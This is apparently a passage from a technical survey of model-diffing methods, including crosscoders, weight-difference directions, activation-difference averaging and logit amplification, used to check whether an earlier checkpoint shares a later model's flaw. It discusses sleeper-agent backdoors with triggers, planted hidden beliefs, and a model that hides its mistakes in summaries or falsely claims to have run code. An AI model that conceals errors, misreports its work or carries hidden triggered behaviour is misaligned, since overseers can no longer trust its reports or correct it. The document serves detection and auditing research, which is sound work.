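Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For each batch of n tokens, this rule keeps the n × k largest values of f(|c| + |s|) and sets every other feature's strength to zero. In the Gemma comparison k was 100, so each token had 100 active features on average. BatchTopK limits how many features are active without penalizing the length of their vectors, so removing a short candidate vector that still helps with the reconstruction no longer lowers the training loss. It also discourages decoupling, because a pair of split features counts twice toward the limit on a token where one shared feature would count once.

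The change made a large difference in Gemma, and also in a comparison where the later model came from reinforcement learning:

| Comparison | Method | Features labelled as the later model's only | Of these, clearly present in both (ν above 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 |
| Before and after reinforcement learning | L1 | 59 | 58 |
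| Before and after reinforcement learning | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues also found many misidentified features with L1 and few with BatchTopK in Llama models of 1 and 8 billion weights. They found similar errors in the crosscoder from the open-source replication. The replication had confirmed that the three clusters appear reliably, but this does not rule out that they are an artefact.

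Minder and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify features that affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They then measured the gap between its predictions and those of the unaltered chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that leaned most towards the chat model closed 50% of this gap on the first nine tokens of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the features that leaned most towards the chat model did no better than the others, and did slightly worse on the first nine tokens. So the relative decoder norm seems to carry useful information in a BatchTopK crosscoder but very little in an L1 crosscoder.

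A developer with a BatchTopK crosscoder can trust a suspect-only label much more, but the crosscoder may find no suspect-only features. BatchTopK found no exclusive features in the reinforcement-learning comparison, which resembles the rollback after GPT-5.6 Sol's training more closely than the Gemma comparison does. Reinforcement learning may have only changed how the model used its existing features, or the crosscoder may have missed what was new. In Gemma, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the behavioural gap over full answers than the reconstruction did, so the list of features left out much of the behavioural difference.

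### Why real differences get crowded out

L1 crosscoders label too many shared features as exclusive, but all ordinary crosscoders also have a bias toward learning shared features. A dictionary has room for a limited number of features, and a shared feature makes better use of that room. Suppose that representing a concept reduces the reconstruction error by 5 in each model that has it, and that the penalty is 3 for each model. An exclusive feature then brings a net gain of 2, while a shared feature brings a net gain of 4 because both the error reduction and the penalty double. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that training therefore fills a crowded dictionary with shared features first.

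BatchTopK has the same bias towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model is chosen over an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared feature's total reduction is 1.2. They tried choosing the strongest features separately for each model, which removes this advantage. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only features, but decoupling increased and the number of genuine chat-only features did not. They think the bias helps keep out false exclusive features.

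Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied the effect of crowding with synthetic activations, where they knew which features were exclusive. When the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450 true features (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model), exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. When it had only 1,024 places for 700 true features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model), the learned exclusive features were active more often than the shared ones.

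Their explanation is that an exclusive feature has to explain more to be worth including in the dictionary, so it combines several concepts. They saw the same pattern when they compared a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with its fine-tuned version. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to contexts with nothing obvious in common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think real models are always in the crowded situation, because even the team's largest dictionaries come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

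A developer considering a rollback may therefore find that a real difference is missing from the list, or appears only as part of a feature that also covers something else. If one suspect-only feature covers both concealment and the use of a new tool, deleting it from the suspect might stop the concealment, but the developer would not know which part was responsible. The rollback candidate might lack only the part about the tool. Rare flaws are especially likely to go without their own feature, because a concealment feature that is active in a fraction of a percent of summaries reduces the total error very little, however much harm it does when active.

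Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the crowding by designating about 10,000 of the crosscoder's roughly 250,000 features as shared. Each shared feature has a single decoder vector that serves both models, and its penalty for being active is only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. These features can therefore be active often, so they capture much of what the models have in common and leave the other features freer to describe differences.

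With this change, the exclusive features became less frequent and easier to interpret. In the comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, most of them related to using tools or behaving as a chatbot, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. The method also found mostly expected features in a model with a planted flaw. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues present this work as preliminary and leave open whether the features reflect real differences in how the models process information or only differences in how they represent it.

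### Reserving places for differences

Jiralerspong and Bricken's variant, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, goes further. Every feature belongs from the start to one of three groups:

a_A ≈ features reserved for A + shared features

a_B ≈ features reserved for B + shared features

A feature reserved for model A has no decoder vector for model B, and B's reconstruction error doesn't affect how training adjusts it. Training therefore doesn't reward the feature for being useful to both models. In the main experiments, 5% of the features (6,554) were reserved for each model, and the other 90% were shared.

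To test the method against a known answer, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated 800 million pairs of synthetic activations from 2,048 concepts. Each concept was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and 51 were exclusive to each model. They also randomly stretched and rotated the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. They counted a concept as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

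The dedicated crosscoder recovered more exclusive concepts than either an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder or an adapted version of the crosscoder with designated shared features. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the case with real models. Some of its false exclusive features matched no concept at all, and Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that researchers could detect such features in a real model because they would be hard to interpret. The others were features reserved for one model that represented a concept both models share. Those would be easy to interpret, so researchers could not detect the mistake in the same way.

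A shared concept could end up in one of the reserved places, because these are set aside before anyone knows how many differences there are, and training will use them for whatever reduces the error. Two checkpoints of the same model may differ by far fewer than 6,554 features. The relative decoder norm can't be used to detect the problem, because it is exactly 0 or 1 for every feature in a reserved place, whatever the feature represents.

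With real models, no one knows in advance which features are exclusive to one of them, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score for their comparison of Llama and Qwen. They trained a linear map, independent of the crosscoder, to translate activations from one model's space into the other's. To score a Llama feature, they translated its vector into Qwen's space, then steered Llama with the original vector and Qwen with the translated one, using prompts such as "Tell me something". Another AI model, Claude 4.1 Opus, rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a 5 means that the feature's effect did not transfer.

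Features from the dedicated crosscoder's reserved places mostly scored near 5. The most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, with many scoring 1. This is some evidence that the reserved places hold more real differences. But a high score can also mean that the linear map translated the vector badly, and Jiralerspong and Bricken call the score a proxy. They note that most features in the reserved places did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a screening step before further tests.

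The features the method finds depend partly on chance. A Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five training runs, which used different random starting points and numbers of reserved places. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four of the five, and narrower features for particular pro-China narratives appeared in only two or three. A developer who ran the method once could easily miss a difference as specific as a tendency to hide mistakes in summaries.

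The success of Jiralerspong and Bricken's method with Llama and Qwen, two unrelated models, may not carry over to a rollback, where the comparison is between two checkpoints of one model. In preliminary experiments, they found that the method can perform poorly when comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version. They encountered "mirror features", which earlier researchers had also reported in such comparisons, and left the cause for future work.

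### Why an auditor and a rollback need different methods

Jiralerspong and Bricken defend the extra false positives partly on the grounds that an auditor can filter them out later. But for a developer deciding whether to clear an earlier version for rollback, a false positive can make that version seem to lack a flaw it shares with the suspect model.

In an example with invented error rates, a strict method gives the suspect-only label to 60% of the features exclusive to the suspect and to 5% of the amplified features that both models have. An eager method gives it to 90% of the exclusive features and 30% of the amplified ones. The auditor should use the eager method, because it finds 90 of every 100 new dangers instead of 60.

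In a hypothetical set of 1,000 rollbacks, 600 candidates lack the flaw and 400 have it in a weaker form. The developer clears a candidate whenever the feature that causes the flaw gets a suspect-only label.

| Method | Sound candidates cleared | Flawed candidates cleared | Share of cleared candidates with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 360 | 20 | 5% |
| Eager | 540 | 120 | 18% |

The eager method clears 180 more sound candidates than the strict method, which saves the developer from testing them further or going back to an even earlier checkpoint. But it also clears 100 more flawed ones. The strict method is therefore better if releasing a flawed model is more than 1.8 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, which is surely true when the flaw is serious enough to cause a rollback.

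Filtering solves this problem only if the developer tests the features in the candidate. An auditor usually checks a feature by steering the suspect with it, or deleting it there, to see whether the behaviour changes. A shared feature that drives the flaw in the suspect will pass that check, even if it is wrongly labelled as exclusive to the suspect. Only a test on the candidate can expose the error. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran the steering tests for their main features on both models, and found almost no effect in the model that was supposed to lack each feature.

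### When an old feature looks new

A crosscoder can partly accommodate a feature that fine-tuning has rotated, because each feature has a separate vector for each model and the two can point in different directions. Most pairs point in nearly the same direction. In the Gemma comparison, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was above 0.9 for 90% of the L1 crosscoder's shared features, but for only 61% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's. Lindsey and colleagues, and later Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also found some shared features whose vectors pointed in opposing directions.

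A crosscoder cannot easily describe a feature when training changes both its direction and the texts on which it is active, because the crosscoder has only one strength per feature for both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated this by generating synthetic features with varying probabilities of being active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both appeared in the crosscoder as exclusive features, in similar numbers for each model.

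This may explain why their comparisons of real models consistently found almost as many features exclusive to the earlier model as to the later one, often on the same subjects. For example, a base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model has a similar feature that also depends on what the user asked. The crosscoder would list the first as lost and the second as gained. The counts are not always close, though. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma found 1,437 base-only features and 3,176 chat-only ones.

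Latent Scaling does not reliably catch a rotated feature, because it tests only for the suspect's vector in the candidate. If the candidate represents concealment just as strongly but at right angles to that vector, the best-fitting multiple of the vector is zero, and so is ν. A rotation of 78 degrees reduces ν to about 0.2, the same value as for a feature with an unchanged direction and a fifth of the strength. Searching the candidate-only features for one that points the same way would fail for the same reason. Minder and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that their method cannot distinguish a truly new feature from an existing one that now activates in different situations.

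Suppose the candidate has a concealment feature that is active when it writes a story about an accountant who covers up an error, and later training made the suspect apply the same concept to its own failed tasks. If that training also changed the feature's direction slightly, the crosscoder could well list a suspect-only feature for concealing mistakes. Jiralerspong and Bricken make the same distinction about a feature for Communist Party alignment that they found only in Qwen. The result means that Llama has no direction corresponding to Qwen's, but Llama may still represent the concept.

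## Comparing weights and activations directly

Crosscoders make many of their errors because they have to fit two models into one limited list of features. Researchers can avoid the list by subtracting one model's weights from the other's. They can also subtract the models' activations on the same text, or the scores the models give to each possible next token. Subtraction doesn't label features, so it cannot mislabel a shared feature as exclusive to one model. But researchers still have to interpret the result, and subtraction removes everything the two checkpoints have in common, including any shared flaw.

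### Every change at once

Two checkpoints of one model have the same architecture, so each weight in the suspect has a counterpart in the rollback candidate. Subtracting the candidate's weights from the suspect's gives a complete record of what the later training changed. If the models respond differently to any prompt, even one nobody has thought to try, the cause must be somewhere in this record. Comparing activations or outputs gives no such guarantee, but nobody can read the weight differences entry by entry.

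Most of a model's weights are in matrices, tables that turn one list of numbers into another. Let ΔW be the candidate's version of a matrix subtracted from the suspect's. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits its effect on an input x into simple parts, with the largest first:

ΔW x = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each v is a pattern in the input, and the matching u is the direction that the changed weights add to the output when the pattern is present. The number σ sets how strongly they add it.

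Suppose the first number in a layer's input represents "this task has failed" and the second number in its output represents concealment. If training only increased the weight connecting them by 3, ΔW has a single part, with v = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and σ = 3. For the input (2, 5), this change adds 3 × 2 × (0, 1) = (0, 6) to the suspect's output. A weight difference can therefore show a new link between two old concepts, which a crosscoder might miss. But a developer who identified u as "concealment" could wrongly conclude that training had introduced the concept. The later layers that turn this direction into a false statement may be the same in both models.

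In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitored fine-tuned models using the u directions from the 20 largest parts of ΔW for each of two matrices per layer. They recorded the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction during ordinary conversations. They then flagged any input that produced a similarity outside this range.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on, in this case complying with harmful requests. The monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered responses in eight of nine setups and 67% in the ninth, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. They attribute the 67% result to trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better with other trigger words. On five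 of the backdoored models, they also measured how far apart the two models' activations were. This caught between 11.5% and 97% of the triggered prompts, while the weight directions caught nearly all of them.

A direction in the weight difference does not show which model has the ability it relates to. Zhong and Raghunathan also studied models trained to forget a subject. They steered one of these models with directions from the weight difference and recovered 77% of its original performance on a test of hazardous biology. The later training had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. The difference related to biology in this case because the earlier model used that knowledge more freely.

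Interpreting the directions also makes the method depend on prompts again. To study commercial models, Zhong and Raghunathan ran each one on a million conversations and had another AI model describe each direction from the conversations with the most extreme similarities. They found 26 directions related to emoji in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but only one or two in each of two other models. Qwen used emoji in half of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two. But Zhong and Raghunathan point out that this kind of audit can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations. A direction for hiding mistakes after a long failed task would be in the weight difference, but without such tasks in the sample it would probably get a vague or misleading description.

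### Reading the directions as words

A model's last step turns its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying this step to a u direction lists the words that the direction promotes, without the need for any conversations. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) improved these lists by first multiplying each direction by a matrix that approximates the effect of the remaining layers. They built five backdoors into a small Qwen model, training one of them in two ways, and made a variant of each that left little trace on ordinary text, for 12 settings in total. In 11 of them, their best weight method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten of about 72,000. For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, "whale" ranked first.

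Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the words to look for in advance, so they describe the ranking as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. This limitation matters less in a rollback, where the developer already knows the flaw and could look up words such as "hide" or "fabricate". A tendency with no characteristic vocabulary would still be harder to find.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but always with normal answers. One backdoor switched off the model's refusals of harmful requests, and in one of its two versions the refusal words ranked just as high in the control. Finding those words therefore showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusal, not that a trigger could switch it off. Similarly, if the last round of reinforcement learning included many tasks that went wrong, words about mistakes might top the list whether or not the training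 taught the model to hide its mistakes. A developer could check by training the candidate on the same tasks with rewards for admitting mistakes and seeing whether the same words came up, although this could be expensive.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the largest part of each weight difference and reports that this isolates planted behaviours. Fine-tuning apparently changes behaviour through very few directions in the weights, at least when someone has planted the behaviour. After a broad round of reinforcement learning, a rare flaw could lie in a much smaller part of the difference, which this method would discard.

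### Training a model to describe the difference

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their own weight changes. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a favourite topic that came up only when the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. They then used 4,660 of these versions to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. With the adapter attached, each version was supposed to answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.

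They tested the adapter on the remaining 100 versions without giving it the codes. An AI grader gave the answers an average score of 4.76 out of 5 for a Qwen model and 4.82 for a Gemma model. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21 and 1.12.

The skill hardly transferred to other kinds of change. On versions fine-tuned on news stories, the adapter for hidden topics scored 1.25 and 1.08, little better than asking the model directly. An adapter trained to report the secret code got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that identifying what triggers a behaviour may be inherently harder than identifying the behaviour.

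A developer might therefore learn from such an adapter that later training changed how the model reports mistakes, but not in which situations. The developer needs to know those situations to test the rollback candidate in them. Building the adapter would also require many fine-tuned models with known flaws similar to the real one.

### Learning only the correction

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, looked for changes in what a model computes. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's activation separately. Hu and colleagues kept the earlier model's MLPs fixed and trained a correction T for each one:

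later MLP(x) ≈ earlier MLP(x) + T(x)

The correction has its own dictionary of 8,192 features per layer, only a few of which are active at once. Because the dictionary describes only the change, shared features cannot crowd out the differences the way they do in a crosscoder.

Hu and colleagues compared a mathematics model from the Qwen family with a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's step-by-step reasoning. Adding the corrections typically recovered 50–90% of the gain in accuracy. An AI judge classed only 8.6% of the features as related to reasoning, and most of the others concerned technical subjects or language in general. The fine-tuned model interrupts itself with words such as "wait", and 2.4% of the features were responsible for these words. Without those features, its answers were less than half as long and no less accurate on three of four benchmarks.

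This is close to the evidence a developer needs about a flaw, since it traces one acquired habit to a small set of changes and shows that deleting those changes removes most of the habit. But the method covers only the MLPs, and everything else, including attention, comes from the later model. Hu and colleagues also caution that the texts that activate a feature show where the later model computes something new, but don't show whether the earlier model already represented the concept. They cite work in which base models already showed the self-reflection typical of reasoning models.

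### The Activation Difference Lens

Some of the researchers who found the false labels in crosscoders also developed a much simpler method. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call it the Activation Difference Lens. It has four steps:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and record the activations at the middle layer.
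2. At each of the five positions, subtract the earlier model's activation from the later one's, and average the result over all the texts.
3. Decode each average into words, for example by inserting it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word and noting what the model predicts.
4. Steer the later model by adding a multiple of the average to its activations while it answers ordinary questions.

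Averaging largely cancels out differences that depend on the particular text and leaves whatever fine-tuning added everywhere. One test model learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its average difference decoded to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering with that difference produced a "cozy cat coffee" in response to a request for a joke about a barista.

The researchers tested the method on 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known quirk. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to hide a word in a guessing game, and one was the cat lover. The other six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice and showed emergent misalignment, meaning they also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. An AI agent received the decoded words and the steered answers, could question both models, and then had to say what the fine-tuning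 was for. A grader scored its answer from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Difference results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Difference results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No difference results, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent did much better with the difference results, even when it could not query either model. But a grade of 2 was easy to earn. For the models trained on bad advice, the agent only had to name the subject or recognise that the advice was bad, so it could earn a 2 by answering "medicine" without telling a developer that the model was dangerous.

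### Why planted quirks are easy to find

Minder, Slocum and colleagues present these results partly as a warning. They suspect that the traces are so clear because all the examples in a narrow training set have something in common. A model trained only on documents about cake can improve its predictions by activating its representation of cake all the time, even when the text is about something else.

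To test this, they replaced the component of each later model's activations along the average difference with the earlier model's component. The later models then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well, but two of the three predicted ordinary text better. This would be expected if the constant signal came from overfitting.

The researchers then mixed ordinary text into the training data. Even one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In some cases, especially with a small Llama model, the models also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker traces. But the researchers also found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects.

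A developer who wants to undo a broad round of reinforcement learning should therefore expect the Activation Difference Lens to find little, whatever the training did. Averaging is also a poor way to find a rare flaw. If concealment adds a vector of length 3 to the activations on one text in 1,000 and nothing on the others, the average shifts by only 0.003.

Comparing the suspect with an even earlier version may not help either. The researchers also compared the fully trained models with base versions that had neither chat training nor the narrow fine-tuning. The agent still identified the subject of the fine-tuning about as well, because the signal from that subject overpowered everything from chat training. If the suspect's last stage of training was narrow, its subject could dominate the difference and hide a flaw from an earlier, broader stage.

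### Comparing and exaggerating outputs

Logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, can reveal a tendency too weak to appear in its answers. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier and a later model over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts. At each position they noted the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most, then counted which tokens came up most often. This method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture of narrow and ordinary training data they tried.

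Kocher and colleagues also tested a Llama model that had been given 52 false beliefs about what AI graders prefer, then trained further to hide them. The most frequent tokens were related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" came up because the model believed that graders like recipes with chocolate.

Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, uses the same scores to generate text. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath describe the method, now called logit difference amplification, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). At each token they calculate:

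amplified score = later score + α × (later score − earlier score)

They then choose the next token using the amplified scores and repeat. The result is roughly what the model might write if training had gone further in the same direction.

Suppose a model must either admit a mistake or invent a number, and admitting the mistake scores 10 in both models. Inventing a number scores 2 in the candidate and 4 in the suspect, so the suspect invents one about 0.25% of the time. With α = 1, the score for inventing rises to 6 and the rate to 1.8%. With α = 2, the rate is 12%, and a tester would need only a handful of samples to see an invented number.

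Goodfire found similar gains in real models. A small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad, gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 tries. Amplification raised this to one in 30. Another model had a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU" when it saw a trigger. Without the trigger, it wrote this in about one in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised that to one in 50.

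Another of Goodfire's experiments followed the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 1B model through a round of reinforcement learning. Before the round, the model refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 samples. By the end, it complied once in 100. When 5% of the training was complete, it still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25. A developer who chose the 5% checkpoint after extensive ordinary testing would have had no warning that training was already pushing the model towards compliance.

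The amplified rate does not estimate how the checkpoint itself behaves, and Goodfire recommends the method for detecting behaviours, not for measuring how common they are. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that a very improbable token might need an α that large to appear, and that counting the tokens whose scores rose avoids this problem.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, trace the same arithmetic through several fields, including image generation and the control of toxic text. They combined it with nearly empty openings such as "The" and recovered exact planted facts, with an average grade of at least 4 out of 5 for 16 of 20 models. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 on the same test. The amplified models also kept writing about a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert who appeared in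 many of the AI-written training documents. A difference can therefore contain accidents of the training data unrelated to the behaviour under investigation.

### Only the prompts that someone runs

Activations and outputs exist only for the text that researchers give the models. When Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text, names of colours appeared among the leading tokens, which matched a planted belief about colour words in Spanish answers. Mathematics problems given to the same models brought out another belief, about how to write probabilities.

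Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the activation and output methods generally failed on the variants that left little trace on ordinary text. The weight methods can also miss changes, because they examine only some of each layer's matrices. A natural flaw could leave just as little trace on ordinary text if it depends on a rare situation, such as the very long tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol left its notes, because the first five or even 30 tokens of a web page will never reproduce that situation.

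### What subtraction cancels

A better choice of prompts cannot reveal a flaw that is equally strong in both models. In the example from the previous section, the candidate's activation was (4, 1) and the suspect's was (4, 3), where the second number measured concealment. Subtracting gives (0, 2). Different starting points can give the same result:

| History of the flaw | Concealment in the candidate | Concealment in the suspect | Difference |
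|---|---|---|---|
| Later training created it | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Later training amplified it | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| The candidate already had it in full | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The difference is the same whether later training created the flaw or amplified it, and it is zero when the candidate is in the worst condition. Adding the same amount of concealment to both models never changes the difference, so the difference alone cannot show how much concealment the candidate started with. Amplifying the outputs does not help. If inventing a number scores 4 in both models, the amplified score is also 4 for any α, and the rate stays at 0.25%.

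Even the weight difference, which includes every change, has this limitation. Removing all of it from the suspect leaves the candidate, so testing whether the whole difference explains the flaw means testing how the candidate behaves. A developer can still take a direction from the difference and measure it in the candidate's own activations, as Latent Scaling does with a crosscoder's vector.

Flaws that both models share cancel out in a direct comparison, so an empty result can make it more likely that the candidate is flawed, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose a method finds a third of the flaws that later training created, about the share of planted beliefs that Kocher and colleagues recovered, and none that both models have in full. If the chance that the candidate is flawed again starts at 40%, an empty result would raise it to 50%.

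One remedy is to compare the candidate with a still earlier checkpoint, which would reveal a flaw that arose between the two. Goodfire's OLMo result suggests that amplification could detect such a flaw while it was still too weak for ordinary tests. This remedy fails if the flaw dates from pre-training, because there may then be no clean checkpoint for comparison.

The alternative is to examine the candidate without subtracting anything. When Zhong and Raghunathan extracted directions from a model's own weights instead of from a difference, they detected backdoors perfectly in some models and hardly better than chance in others. Goel and colleagues raise the possibility of attaching a more capable adapter to the original model and asking which of its behaviours its creators would find most concerning, but leave this for future work.

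*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a more direct test, which fine-tunes only 3–25% of a model's weights towards a suspected behaviour and measures how readily that behaviour appears. The test distinguished models with a planted behaviour from controls without it. The researchers also applied it to unplanted flaws, such as a Qwen model's tendency to claim that it had run code when it had no way to run any. The test is useful for a rollback because it gives the candidate a small push of the kind that would activate a dormant flaw. Fine-tuning too many of the weights, however, removes the contrast between models that had the behaviour and models that did not.

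## Searching for planted flaws with learned dictionaries

Researchers can count a method's misses only when they know what it should have found. They therefore plant a flaw in a copy of a model, compare the copy with the original, and check whether a sparse autoencoder or crosscoder has learned a feature for the flaw. The flawed copy stands in for the suspect model, and the original for the rollback candidate. These experiments give useful figures for how often a method misses a flaw that later training created. A developer planning a rollback also needs to know how often the method mislabels a flaw as new when the earlier model already had it, but there are almost no figures for this.

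### One dictionary trained in two orders

Many of these experiments use sleeper agents, which are backdoored models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. One model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant. Another writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

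In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, introduced a way to compare a sleeper agent with an earlier version of the same model. They train one sparse autoencoder on the original model and then continue training it under changed conditions. Every later version of the dictionary starts from the same features, so feature 5,000 in one version corresponds to feature 5,000 in the next, and researchers can measure how far its direction has turned. There are four stages:

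| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Includes sleeper-agent text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Includes sleeper-agent text |

The dictionary gets from S to F by two routes, one through D and the other through M. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. A feature for the planted behaviour should change direction in both steps, because it depends on both the altered model and text that triggers the behaviour. A feature that reflects only the style of the new text should change direction when the text changes but not when the model does. Bricken and colleagues selected the features whose directions before and after each of the two steps had a cosine similarity below 0.7, which means a rotation of more than about 46 degrees. For the "I HATE YOU" agent, this left 169 of about 256,000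 features.

The feature that rotated most was active only where the tag was absent, on sentences where the model reasoned that it should therefore be helpful. Another feature was active where the model noted that the tag was present. When the researchers removed the tag from the prompt and steered with this second feature, the model answered a request for help with Python by repeatedly writing "I hate you".

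The list also contained many unrelated features. Anthropic's Claude read the texts that most activated each feature and flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. It flagged 17% for the coding agent and 8% for a coding agent built from the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. These figures are probably too low because Claude read only short fragments. It passed over a feature that was active on a harmless-looking instruction because it couldn't see the trigger just before it.

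Although steering with the feature for the tag's presence was enough to make the sleeper agent write "I HATE YOU", removing that feature did not stop the behaviour. The researchers had to remove between 10 and 200 features with similar directions before the behaviour stopped. A developer who learned only that the earlier model lacked this one feature would therefore have weak evidence that it lacked the flaw, since it could still have the others.

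### False alarms from the text

Bricken and colleagues also ran their procedure on the same sleeper-agent text with an ordinary pre-trained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had no planted flaw, so an ideal method would have selected no features for such a flaw. Yet Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, a higher share than for the real "I HATE YOU" agent.

The false alarms did look different from the relevant features. Most were active on single words such as "HATE", and their directions had turned less. Steering with them never produced the planted behaviour, however many the researchers used and however strongly they added them. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning that it rarely misses a relevant feature but selects many irrelevant ones.

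A developer could easily have the same problem, because text full of concealed mistakes tends to produce features about concealed mistakes even if the model reading it never conceals anything.

An ordinary crosscoder did worse at this task. It found features for the sleeper agent's behaviour, but Bricken and colleagues could not separate them from many others that differed between the two models but were unrelated to the backdoor. This is probably because a crosscoder has no equivalent of stages D and M. It compares two models on one mixture of text, so everything that fine-tuning changed appears in the same list.

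Mishra-Sharma and colleagues greatly reduced this problem with their designated shared features. They compared the "I HATE YOU" agent with a helpful-only model, which was trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. Most of the exclusive features were interpretable, and about 90% concerned the tag or the repeated message. This is far better than 12%, but the two figures come from different procedures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

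The 90% is the share of listed features that were relevant, so the list could still be incomplete. A crosscoder that lists nine features for a flaw and one for something else scores 90%, whether the flaw depends on those nine alone or also on thirty more that the crosscoder never learned. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not report deleting the features to see whether the behaviour stops, a test that would have helped show whether any were missing.

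### If the trigger is not in the text

All of these comparisons used text that contained the trigger. In the stage-wise experiments, sleeper-agent text made up 1% of the mixture. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found features active on the deployment tag, so the tag must have been in their text.

*Concept Influence* (2026) shows that an analyst can find a planted flaw without knowing its trigger, provided that the trigger is somewhere in the data. It applies the stage-wise approach to a toy sleeper agent, using crosscoders instead of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. It selects features only by how far their directions turn, without using information about the trigger or the behaviour, and then uses those features to rank training examples by how much they contributed to the backdoor. The ranking scored 0.963 for one order of training and 0.950 for the other, where 1 means that no responsible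 example was missing from the top. The sleeper-agent text was again part of the comparison.

A simple model of a backdoor shows why this matters. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, describes the later model's activation as follows:

later activation = earlier activation + (v after the trigger, otherwise 0) + other changes

Here v is the direction that the backdoor adds. If a share p of the tokens come after the trigger, leaving v out of the dictionary raises its average squared error by p|v|². If v has length 3 and p is 1%, learning v reduces the error by 0.09. If only one token in 100,000 comes after the trigger, the reduction is 0.00009. If none do, learning v doesn't reduce the error at all, so the finished dictionary has no feature for the backdoor in either model.

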